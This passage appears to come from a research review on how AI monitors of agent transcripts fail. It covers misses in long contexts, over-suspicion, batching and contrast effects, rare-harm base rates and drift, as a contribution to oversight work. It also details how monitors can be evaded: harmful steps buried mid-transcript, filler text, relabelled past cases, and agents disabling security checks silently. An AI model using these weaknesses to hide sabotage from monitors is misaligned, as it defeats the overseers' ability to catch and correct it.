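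When Martin and Roger moved an obvious command to different places in a transcript, the monitors had the most trouble detecting it in the middle. Martin and Roger also put harmless sessions before and after the firewall cases. With 500,000 tokens before and 100,000 after, a model answering without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the harmful actions. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. The text after a harmful action seems to cause much of the decline, since the models could identify the obvious commands when the transcript ended immediately after them.

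More reasoning usually raised the detection rate, although a larger reasoning budget did not help GPT-5.4 on the firewall cases and Opus 4.6 did not use its extra budget. Reasoning may have been especially valuable because the monitor had to give its verdict on the first line, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to decide before writing anything about the transcript. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models on 2,904 coding transcripts and found that extra reasoning hardly changed the scores of the strongest models. But Apollo required every model to write a detailed justification, and it suggests that writing the justification may have provided most of the benefit of reasoning.

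Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate more precisely than that. One model may therefore have had a stricter threshold than another, which makes their comparisons between models less reliable than their comparisons between lengths for one model. Every harmful action took up only a short stretch of the transcript. They suspect that harm spread over many steps would be even harder to detect, but they did not test this. They made the long transcripts by joining separate sessions, so the text changes subject abruptly. Going by Chroma's results with shuffled text, a transcript of one continuous day's work could be harder to monitor than these.

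### Monitors that became too suspicious

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Alicia Yang and colleagues describe a different failure. They tested seven Claude models, the newest of them from the 4.5 generation, on transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends and then pays them. In the harmful versions, the agent does one of four things:

- pays someone whose email address differs from the right one by a letter
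- pays the wrong person for a role, such as "the Logistics Lead"
- splits a forbidden payment into several smaller ones
- takes money from a budget category that the user ruled out

Each harmful transcript had a matching version without the violation. The monitor gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The transcripts fell into six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000.

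With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless transcripts narrowed as the transcripts grew, and above 50,000 tokens it was close to zero. Yang and colleagues report that in transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones. They call this paranoia and argue that an overloaded model that can't keep track of events treats them as suspicious by default.

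The collapse was clearest for the altered address and the split payment. For the other two violations, the monitor separated harmful from harmless transcripts poorly at every length, so length can't be the main reason. The poor results may instead come from the monitor's instructions. Under these, an action without explicit authorisation is not suspicious, and suspicion is justified only if the agent shares sensitive information externally or uses it in some "nefarious way". A payment from the wrong budget category doesn't obviously qualify. This fits the third view, that monitors often fail because nobody has told them what to check.

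The payment task comes from *SHADE Arena*, a benchmark published in 2025. The best monitor in that benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it would score a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one 87% of the time. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. Monitors were already too suspicious before anyone lengthened these transcripts, and even the best sometimes overreacted to minor mistakes in harmless ones.

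### Whether length or the added text is to blame

To make their transcripts longer, Yang and colleagues inserted blocks in which the agent searches through emails and files. Their appendix measures how much this changed the content:

| Violation | Added text at 20,000–30,000 tokens | Added text above 50,000 tokens | Similarity to the original sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered address | 10% | 58% | fell from 0.90 to 0.43 |
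| Wrong person for a role | 2% | 53% | fell from 1.00 to 0.49 |
| Split payment | 8% | 6% | rose from 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Forbidden budget category | 36% | 53% | fell from 0.66 to 0.48 |

For the first two violations, the share of added text jumped to almost half at 30,000 tokens, the same length at which harmless transcripts began to score higher than harmful ones. Because length and content changed together, it is hard to tell which made the monitors suspicious.

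The added text also counted as suspicious under the scoring guide, which assigned a 3 to an agent that gathers information beyond what the task needs and a 4 to one that gathers it for no apparent purpose. An agent that spends half its time on irrelevant searches fits those descriptions. The instructions also included a contradictory rule that reading available information is never suspicious. Even if the monitor noticed every violation, the searches could have narrowed the gap. If a harmless transcript already gets a 4, a violation can add at most one point on a five-point scale.

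The split payments are the best evidence that length itself matters, because the gap collapsed even though the content hardly changed. But monitors often refused to judge these transcripts, apparently because they treated them as requests to help with money laundering. Haiku 4.5 refused in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on length. The figures for added text are also puzzling, because the original transcripts were typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long, so a transcript of more than 50,000 tokens should contain far more than 6% added text.

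*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates length from content more cleanly, although it tests retrieval rather than monitoring. The researchers asked models to find a fact in contexts of 512 to 32,000 tokens, filling the same positions with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the fact. At equal length, the loss of accuracy depended on the content. A single statement that gave a rival answer made the loss 9 to 110 times as large.

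If this finding also holds for monitors, the 800,000 tokens in Martin and Roger's experiment impaired the monitor mainly because they were full of commands that resembled the harmful ones. Neutral text of the same length might have impaired it much less. But the finding comes from contexts of at most 32,000 tokens, and length may have effects that appear only in longer ones.

Some evidence also suggests that length alone does not raise monitors' suspicion scores. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) used monitors to detect when a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer to a medical question. The correlation between length and suspicion score, calculated separately for each type of text, ranged from −0.43 to +0.02, so longer texts did not consistently get higher scores. The texts also differed in content, so the comparison can't fully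 isolate the effect of length.

### Two monitors that collapsed and five that did not

Xu avoided the problem of changing content by choosing the surrounding text at random, whether or not the transcript contained a violation. The monitors read agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, made up of tool calls and results, with the customer's data appearing halfway through. They also received a second run of the same request and a rule for comparing the two runs, a combination that had worked well in short exchanges.

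Five of the seven models did about as well on long sessions as on short ones, or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, were nearly perfect on the shortest sessions but lost up to 39 points of balanced accuracy and were barely better than chance at 64 turns. Short-session scores did not predict which models would get worse.

Averaging the models hides this, because their mean balanced accuracy fell from 90.0% on single exchanges to 86.3% at 16 turns, which looks like a mild decline in every model. As a check, Xu also gave the monitors only one run, which contained no usable evidence. Their accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, close to the 50% expected by chance.

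The two models that collapsed are old and were not among the strongest when Xu tested them, so the result is weak evidence of how often current monitors would fail this way. But it shows that a monitor that performs well on short transcripts won't necessarily do so on long ones. Sixty-four turns is short compared with a day of an agent's work, so the five stable models might do worse on longer transcripts.

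For *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR gave agents a main software task and a second task that the monitor did not know about, then measured how often monitors flagged the transcript. The main tasks would take a person from two minutes to several hours. METR found no convincing relationship between task length and how easily monitors caught the agent.

However, when METR read the monitors' explanations, it found that some of the weaker models missed the second task entirely, more often when the main task was longer. In one case, GPT-4o overlooked a combinatorics puzzle that the agent had solved halfway through a machine-learning exercise, and put the probability that anything was wrong at zero. The experiment used only six main tasks, and METR thinks the experiment's limitations probably explain why it found no overall trend.

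### Newer models on real sessions

More recent models still do worse on longer inputs, at least on a related task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor read the session up to that point and had to identify the decision the user most needed to check, citing one or two pieces of evidence. Many of these decisions were not sabotage, but the monitor still had to find one important detail in a long record.

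As monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 cited the right evidence in an average of 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions (typically about 9,500 tokens) and 42.2% of the longest third (typically about 86,000 tokens). The same models also did worse with larger inputs on two tests in which they compared code with its documentation, although the decline on one was modest.

The sessions varied naturally in length, so the longer ones may also have contained harder decisions. Each third has only about 33 sessions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

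The drop can't be due to a stricter threshold, because the instructions told the monitor that every session contained a decision worth checking and required it to name one. But a longer session contains more wrong answers to choose from. Suppose a monitor picks the most important-looking of 20 items and is right 67% of the time. If it has 180 items to choose from and judges each one equally well, it will be right only about 37% of the time, assuming the bell curves of signal detection theory. The longest sessions were about nine times as long as the shortest, so the extra wrong answers alone could produce a drop like the one Sun and colleagues found.

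### Whether sensitivity or the threshold changes

Martin and Roger's comparison of short and long transcripts doesn't show whether monitors lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to flag. That would require the false-alarm rate at each length, and Martin and Roger established only that it was below 2%.

Their results on position are more informative. A harmless transcript contains no harmful command to move, so the false-alarm rate is the same whichever position the researchers are testing. When a monitor detects a command near the end of a transcript but misses it in the middle of one of the same length, a stricter threshold can't be the reason. If it caught 90% of commands near the end and 60% in the middle, for example, its d′ would be 1.03 lower for those in the middle, whatever its false-alarm rate:

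z(90%) − z(60%) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

So at least part of the decline is a real loss of sensitivity. The monitor may get weaker evidence from every command in the middle of the transcript, or it may miss some commands completely and classify the rest as well as before. Psychologists try to make the same distinction in human observers, where the first possibility corresponds to a flatter curve and the second to lapses.

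A monitor's written explanation can help to distinguish them. METR found that most monitors noticed the agent's unrelated behaviour but often did not consider it suspicious enough to flag. METR had set each monitor's cut-off so that it flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, so when a monitor missed a harmful transcript, it had rated that transcript less suspicious than some innocent ones. Lowering the cut-off would have caught more harmful transcripts but also raised more false alarms. In signal detection terms, the monitor lacked sensitivity rather than having too strict a threshold, even though it had noticed the behaviour.

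Only one of these studies published both error rates for a monitor that saw more or less of the same transcript. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, had Claude Sonnet carry out office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, where it sometimes leaked sensitive data. Claude Haiku then judged each step, either on its own or with the three most recent actions. They tested it on 38 transcripts with a violation and 34 without:

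| What the judge saw | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 52.6% (20 of 38) | 38.2% (13 of 34) | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| One step with recent history | 57.9% (22 of 38) | 47.1% (16 of 34) | 0.27 | −0.06 |

With the history, the judge flagged more of everything. Its threshold fell, but its poor sensitivity did not improve, even though the history should have helped, because the steps of a leak can look harmless separately. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that history makes the judge "more alarmed overall, not more discriminating".

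The numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. The whole difference is two more violations caught and three more false alarms. Each value of d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, three times the difference between them. The lower threshold could also be due to chance. Even if the judge kept all its original flags and added five new ones, the result would fall just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06).

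The labels may also make the judge look worse than it was. They came mostly from fixed rules about which tools the agent had used, so an external email sent after the agent had read sensitive data could count as a violation even if the email contained none of that data. The judge would then be marked wrong for correctly letting the email pass.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also built their own monitor, which predicts violations from statistics on earlier transcripts. It caught 94.7% of the violations with 11.8% false alarms, but this isn't good evidence that the right monitor can benefit from history, because the monitor also knew the category of each task, and almost all the violations occurred in two of the four categories. Flagging every transcript in those two categories would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) in their full set of 357 transcripts and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe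 ones (12%).

### Why one study finds silence and another over-suspicion

The choice of models probably doesn't explain why Martin and Roger's monitors missed more while Yang's became too suspicious. Yang and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Apollo Research found that Claude models tend to give lower severity scores than others. In one of Apollo's examples, an agent asked to fix a bug ran an entire production pipeline and changed real data. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but scored it 2 out of 10, while GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. So Claude models are not generally suspicious, although Apollo mostly tested newer ones than Yang did.

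The instructions and the added text are a better explanation. Yang's scoring guide treated unnecessary searches as suspicious, and the researchers lengthened most of the transcripts by adding unnecessary searches. Martin and Roger added ordinary coding work, told their monitors which legitimate activities to ignore, and adjusted the instructions until false alarms were rare. Most errors from a monitor set up this way will be misses.

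Length can also produce either result without any change in how well a monitor judges individual actions. Suppose a monitor flags a transcript whenever at least one action looks bad enough, and that each harmless action has a probability f of looking that bad. For a harmless transcript of n actions, the false-alarm rate is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance of flagging a harmless transcript rises quickly with the number of steps, n. The judge in *SafetyDrift* that saw one step at a time flagged 38.2% of safe transcripts, which averaged roughly eight steps. If one flagged step was enough to flag a transcript, the false alarm rate per step, f, was about 5.6%. At that rate, the judge would flag more than 99% of harmless transcripts with 100 steps. It would seem to have become oversensitive, even though f had not changed.

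Now suppose the monitor has to keep its false-alarm rate at 2% per transcript, whatever the length. With 100 actions, it can wrongly flag about one harmless action in 5,000. With 10,000 actions, it can wrongly flag only about one in 500,000, so it needs much stronger evidence to flag anything. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, a monitor that missed 1% of harmful actions in the shorter transcripts would miss about 10% in the longer ones, and one that missed 20% would miss about 58%. The miss rate rises roughly tenfold in the first case and threefold in the second, both within the range that Martin and Roger found.

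Some of the extra misses in long transcripts may therefore occur because the monitor has to search through more harmless actions without raising more false alarms. A careful person would also miss more under that constraint. An observer who knew which sessions the researchers had added could ignore them and avoid these misses, but a monitor doesn't have that information.

This can't be the whole explanation. Moving a command from the end of a transcript to the middle doesn't change the number of harmless actions, yet it makes monitors less likely to catch the command. The monitors also missed obviously harmful commands, which few harmless actions resemble. They caught more of those commands when Martin and Roger inserted reminders to look for harm, even though the reminders added no evidence about what the agent did.

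## Whether repetition and rare targets change verdicts

A run of harmless items can make a monitor less likely to flag the next harmful one only if the model receives something from that run, and it receives nothing when each item is judged in a separate call. When many items share a context, earlier items do change later verdicts, but in one careful experiment each approval made the judge slightly stricter. Rarity is a separate problem, because small models that search a list for harmful sentences find a smaller share of them when the list contains fewer. And when harm is rare enough, almost all the alerts a monitor sends to its human reviewers are false, even if its error rates never change.

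### Items judged in separate calls

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters one sentence per call and asked whether it was harmful. In one of their collections of online comments, about 11% of the sentences were toxic. They also scored the models on a version in which half were. The false-alarm rates here follow from their published figures:

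| Model | Detection rate, 11% toxic | Detection rate, 50% toxic | False alarms, 11% toxic | False alarms, 50% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94.5% | 93.1% | 13% | 13% |
| Mistral | 97.5% | 96.9% | 30% | 30% |

The toxic share more than quadrupled, yet every rate changed by less than two percentage points. This is expected when each comment is judged in a separate call, because the model can't tell how many of the others are toxic. A human observer would have noticed the difference and, on Craig's account, adjusted to it. This steadiness is a drawback when a model flags too much. On the original collection, LLaMA-3 flagged 37% of the comments, and 72% of those flags were wrong. A person might have learned to flag less, but the model would keep flagging as before.

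A monitor with a memory is the exception. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models that see similar past cases, with the recorded decisions, before they approve or deny a new request. Changing only the labels on three past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed the same effect. The experiment detected no effect in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, and in one version of the test the labels had the opposite effect on GPT-6.1 Sol. An instruction reduced the effect but did not remove it.

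These were approval decisions rather than searches for sabotage. But most transcripts are harmless, so a monitor's memory will consist mostly of cases it cleared. Those records could make a monitor built on a model like DeepSeek's more lenient, and might make no difference to one built on a model like Opus 5.5.

### Verdicts that depend on the other items

Developers who put many items into one call assume that the grader is separable, meaning that an item gets the same verdict in every batch and slot. If a model flags an item in a share p of random batches, the item's verdicts in two such batches differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is zero if p is 0 or 1, and 18% if the model flags the item in 90% of batches.

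Xie and Alanwar measured this disagreement in five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model graded 2,000 items per task, alone and in batches of 25, and the researchers assigned the items to batches at random three times. For comparison, they also kept a batch the same and made a trivial change, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction. The ranges cover the five models:

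| Task | Decisions changed by a new random batching | Decisions changed by the most disruptive trivial change |
|---|---|---|
| Rating harm in social-media comments | 13–16% | 4–7% |
| Marking students' short answers | 11–22% | 4–8% |
| Predicting a review's star rating | 3–4% | 1–2% |

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the first two tasks. The star ratings barely changed because that task is easy and few reviews are borderline. On the first two tasks, decisions were less likely to change if the model was sure about an item when it graded it alone, but 6% to 21% of those decisions still changed between batches. For example, Qwen3-4B marked a student's correct answer as correct when it graded the answer alone, as partly correct in two batches and as correct again in a third.

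Average accuracy hardly registered any of this. On the first two tasks, the models' AUC differed between batched and single grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. Two sets of decisions can contain equally many errors without containing the same ones. If e₁ is the share of decisions that are wrong in one batching, e₂ the share in another, and e₁₂ the share that are wrong in both, then the share that changes is

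e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

because a yes/no decision differs between the two only when exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose a monitor gets 30 of 100 items wrong in each batching. If they are the same 30, no decision changes. If the errors don't overlap at all, 60 decisions change, and accuracy is 70% both times.

Small shifts in scores also change disproportionately many decisions, because some items always lie close to the threshold. Xie and Alanwar calculate that if scores follow bell curves and half the items are above the threshold, a context that contributes only 1% of the variance in scores changes 4.5% of the decisions, and one that contributes 10% changes 14.4%. A developer who measures a 90% detection rate on a batched test set therefore can't assume the monitor would catch the same 90% in different batches.

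For some models, batching also changed the threshold for calling a comment harmful. Gemma-4 rated 49% of the comments as harmful when shown one at a time and 31% in batches, although its AUC hardly changed (0.827 and 0.835). Granite's rate fell from 59% to 43%, while GLM-4's stayed at 48%. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 points. This drop resembles the growing caution of a human observer, but most of the disruption from batching appeared even in short batches. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the single-item verdicts, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty.

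To test how context affects a verdict, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it judged a target item and edited what came before. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the target, while replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Lowering all the earlier verdicts by one level, which on the harm scale means treating the previous comments as milder, changed 8% to 54%. Decisions were most stable for the first item in a batch, which has no verdicts before it. Reordering the other items changed 4% of decisions on the first item, compared with 10% to 12% in the other positions they checked.

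So a monitor that sees its own earlier verdicts does not judge each item independently. But the batches were random, and each contained roughly the usual mix of harmful and harmless comments. We would need to analyze the verdicts in order to learn whether a run of harmless verdicts makes another one more or less likely.

### Contrast instead of habituation

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, examined whether AI judges' decisions to accept or reject research proposals depended on the decision just before. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 proposals 200 times, with all 30 in one context and in a new random order each time. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that immediately followed an acceptance. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.9 to 8.9 percentage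 points.

Part of that difference is mechanical. Every batch contained each proposal once, so after a good proposal there was one fewer good proposal left to come. If a judge always accepted the same proposals and always rejected the rest, this alone would produce a difference of 1/29, or 3.4 points, and it can't produce more. The whole interval lies above that figure. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each proposal:

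log-odds of acceptance = θ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γ + u

Here θ is the proposal's quality, and Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the last three verdicts (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). The term γ applies only to the first proposal in a batch, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. The estimate of β₁ was negative for all three judges, so an acceptance made the next proposal less likely to be accepted. Gemini's verdicts depended only on the previous verdict, while Claude's depended on the previous three.

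Li and Ding found what psychologists call a contrast effect in AI judges, in which an item looks worse beside good ones and better beside bad ones. Habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring, would do the opposite. Each acceptance would make the next more likely, and the judge could miss a bad item late in a good run. If "accept" corresponds to "harmless", a monitor with the contrast effect would be slightly more likely to flag an action after a run of harmless ones. It would be most lenient just after flagging something, which is a weakness if harmful steps come in clusters.

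Although the proposals were always the same, the judge's leniency varied from batch to batch, and it varied more than the verdicts within a batch did. For GPT-5.4-mini, the variance of batch leniency (u) was 1.17. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in a typical batch would have a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter.

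An earlier paper, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), also found a contrast effect. Models that had just rated highly relevant documents gave later documents lower scores than did models that had started with less relevant ones. Similarly, Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported in 2016 that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires avoid long streaks of the same decision.

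In contrast, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that when a prompt contains labelled examples, models favour the most common label among them. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) tested models on finding wrong steps in a chain of reasoning, a task that resembles monitoring. Between 66% and 95% of the steps in the examples were correct. In one comparison, a model prompted with the examples caught 42 of 104 wrong steps, while a separate predictor that learned from the same examples caught 93, so the examples contained enough information to find most of the errors. But the experiment had no condition with a balanced set of examples, so we can't tell how many of the model's 62 misses were caused by the imbalance.

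The two findings are compatible if models treat the two kinds of history differently. Labelled examples come with answers that the model has reason to trust, and the most common answer is often a good guess. When a model judges a batch of proposals, it can compare them, and after accepting a strong one it may hold the next to a higher standard. A monitor could face either situation, depending on whether its context contains past cases with recorded outcomes or a series of items to judge.

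### Longer runs of one-sided verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a long, uneventful watch. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item either alone or after a conversation containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The earlier answers were 90% "yes" in one condition, 90% "no" in another and evenly split in a third.

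After a history of mostly "yes", the models answered "yes" about five points more often than with no history. For a monitor, that would mean becoming more lenient after a run of harmless items, as in a vigilance decrement. But across all the models, the shift was as large after 5 turns as after 50, whereas a human decrement builds up during the watch. Verdicts on borderline items changed most. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed, at least when Temkit averaged over the three kinds of history, so the evidence does not suggest that a run of harmless items makes models miss obvious harm.

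It is also unclear whether the shift happened because the history was one-sided. In the text, Temkit describes the mostly "no" and the balanced histories as pushing models towards "no", by 11 and 10 points. But under the formula that defines the score, the same numbers mean that both pushed models towards "yes". If the formula is right, every kind of history made the models more lenient, and the mostly "yes" history did so least, which would again be a contrast effect. A follow-up on code review, which measured the probability of the first word directly, fits the formula better than the text. Both GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B became more likely to answer "yes" after either kind of one-sided history.

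Some results hint at a growing effect. In the main experiment, the shift after balanced histories grew slightly but significantly as the conversation got longer. In the follow-up, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of answering "yes" was 13 points higher after 50 mostly "yes" turns than after 5. GPT-4.1 Nano showed no clear change, and Llama 3.2 3B is far smaller than any model a developer would choose as a monitor. Still, a developer whose monitor judges many steps in one conversation would want to check for the same drift.

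### Whether monitors miss more when harm is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Ghorbanpour and Fraser ran an experiment that could reveal a similar effect in models. They gave models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. At each list length (600 to 6,000 tokens in the main experiment), they varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50% and tested 128 random lists at each setting.

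All three models caught a larger share of the harmful sentences when these were more common. When harmful sentences were most common, the models also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. A lower threshold for flagging is the usual explanation when detections and false alarms rise together, and the users of DiagnosUs changed in the same way when their feedback contained more cancerous cells. Given a list, the models also flagged close to the true number of harmful sentences, even when they picked the wrong ones, whereas in separate calls they had flagged far too many. A list apparently gives a model a fair idea of how common harm is, and the model adjusts how much it flags.

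This is evidence of a prevalence effect in small models that search a list of unrelated sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser did not calculate d′ or c, so some of the improvement could be a gain in sensitivity, for instance if harmful sentences serve as examples that make others easier to recognise. Even when harmful sentences were rarest, they made up one in 20, whereas a monitor of real agents may check many thousands of transcripts for each harmful one.

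A model can also learn about rarity from its instructions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told six models that an AI had written a given share of a set of German texts, then asked them to judge whether each text was AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal observer would shift the log-odds of every answer by ln 16, or 2.77. Before post-training, the stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

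Most of the finished models thus overreacted to the stated share, mainly by moving their threshold. If monitors behave the same way, telling them how rare sabotage is could make them miss far more of it than the figure justifies. However, the size of the shift is unreliable, because the models were poor at recognising AI-written text to begin with, and rewording the sentence about the share cut Gemma 3 4B's shift from 10.65 to 5.61.

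A monitor may nearly always answer "harmless" for reasons unrelated to how rare harmful cases are. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) asked three vision models whether a picture contained a plain yellow square, and half of the pictures did. When the other 255 shapes were textured yellow squares, the models missed the target about half the time and almost never reported one that wasn't there. A tester who saw only those errors might wrongly blame rare targets. To identify a prevalence effect, a tester has to compare the same model's answers at two or more base rates.

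Very rare failures are hard to study because a random sample may contain none. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had three small models call a tool repeatedly and made the tool fail at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. Random sampling produced no failures at the three lowest rates, so Mao had to run the test again with failures guaranteed. At a rate of one in 10,000, even a run of 10,000 calls has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The study drew on human vigilance research, but it measured the models' stated confidence and the length of their explanations, not whether they detected the failures.

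An experiment to settle the question for AI monitors should therefore insert a fixed set of test actions, some harmful and some harmless but similar, and vary only the actions that come before them. For example, the monitor could judge 200 other actions, of which half, a tenth, a hundredth or none are harmful, and then judge one test action. The test action and the length of the context would stay the same, so any change in the detection rate or false-alarm rate would come from the proportion of harmful actions before it. Together, the two rates would show whether the monitor's sensitivity or its threshold had changed. The experiment would need about 700 harmful test actions in each condition to reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 85%.

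Three further conditions would show how the mix affects verdicts. The first would remove the monitor's earlier verdicts but keep the texts it judged. The second would state the true base rate in the instructions. In the third, the monitor would judge each test action in a separate call, where the mix should make no difference. The results would matter most for monitors that follow an agent step by step in one conversation, because their context fills up with their own "harmless" verdicts.

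### Ten harmful transcripts in ten million

When harmful transcripts are rare, nearly all alerts can be false even if the monitor's error rates never change. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million transcripts in separate calls, and ten of them are harmful. With a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, it flags nine of the harmful transcripts and about 200,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 22,000 is real. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take more than 33,000 hours, or a week's work for about 830 people.

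An operator without that many reviewers has to flag less. If the monitor's sensitivity stays the same (d′ of 3.34), a higher threshold has these effects:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Harmful transcripts caught, out of ten | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200,000 | 9.0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 6.8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.02% | 2,000 | 4.2 | 1 in 480 |
| 0.002% | 200 | 2.2 | 1 in 92 |

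The figures assume that the bell curves hold even for the most unusual transcripts, so they are least trustworthy in the bottom rows. Even if that assumption is wrong, the operator still gets a manageable number of alerts by accepting more misses, which makes the monitor seem less vigilant although its judgment hasn't changed.

Pinterest faces a similar problem when it uses a language model to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views violate a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of the flags false. Pinterest therefore writes the model's instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping the detection rate above a minimum. This suits estimating a total, because one missed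 item makes little difference, but in a search for sabotage a single miss could be serious.

How strict the threshold should be depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In signal detection theory, the threshold with the lowest expected cost satisfies

c × d′ = ln[(1 − π)/π] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where π is the base rate. For the monitor in the top row of the table, c × d′ is about 1.29, and π is one in a million. That threshold is therefore the best choice only if a miss costs about 276,000 times as much as a false alarm. If checking an alert costs $10, a miss would have to cost about $2.8 million. An operator who puts the damage lower should raise the threshold, and one who fears a catastrophe should lower it and pay for more reviewers.

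Harmful transcripts are also rare among the alerts that reviewers see at any of these thresholds. Even in the bottom row of the table, reviewers would see about 91 false alerts for every real one. That is close to the target rate at which people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of the tools. If reviewers missed the same share, they and the monitor together would catch about 1.5 of the ten harmful transcripts. The comparison is loose, because reviewers can take their time, read the monitor's explanation and investigate further. But they also learn from experience that almost every alert is false, and the Claude Code users who accepted 93% of requests stopped paying close attention.

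Companies reduce this load with automated filters. At Anthropic, the filters leave staff about 50 transcripts a week to review. If 10 million transcripts produced 200,000 alerts each week and reviewers picked 50 of them at random, they would find a real one about once every eight and a half years. Reviewers who read so few transcripts can find harm only if the filters rank the real alerts near the top, so the filters' mistakes matter as much as the monitor's.

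## Whether a monitor grows less accurate over months of use

A monitor with fixed weights can miss more harmful actions in September than in January because the transcripts it reads have changed. Detectors of AI-written text and harmful prompts have become less accurate in this way, some slowly and others suddenly when a new model appeared. Replacing the model behind a monitor can also change its verdicts, for better or worse. Most of the evidence comes from related systems such as these detectors, so it tells us more about how monitors of agents could become less accurate than about how often they do.

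### How a fixed monitor can get worse

A fixed monitor's overall detection rate falls when the kinds of harm it detects less often become more common. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the kinds its developer tested and 50% of a kind nobody thought to test. When the untested kind makes up 10% of harmful transcripts, the monitor catches 90.5% of all harmful transcripts. When the untested kind makes up 60%, the monitor catches 68%, even though its detection rate for each kind hasn't changed.

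Four changes can make a monitor less accurate. A company might test its monitor in January on agents that fix bugs in a website. In March, the agents start managing the company's servers. Deleting files and changing access rights are routine there, so the monitor has to tell sabotage from maintenance in a setting where it hasn't been tested. In May, a newer agent arrives. The old one usually explained in its reasoning why it was switching off a security check, but the new one switches it off without comment. In July, the provider retires the model that the monitor runs on, and the replacement gives the same transcripts lower suspicion scores. Finally, the company may still be using the threshold it chose in January, the score that only 1% of harmless transcripts exceeded. By September, typical scores have changed, so the same threshold lets much more harm through.

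### New work and new behaviour

Harmless material can change enough to mislead a detector. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), Ren, Raghavan and Garg tested a published method for estimating how much of a collection of text is AI-written. After training on scientific abstracts from 2010, the method estimated that 15.1% of sentences in abstracts from 2020 were AI-written, when the true share was close to zero. A monitor of agents could likewise raise more false alarms as ordinary work changes. If its operator responded by raising the alarm threshold, the monitor would miss more harm.

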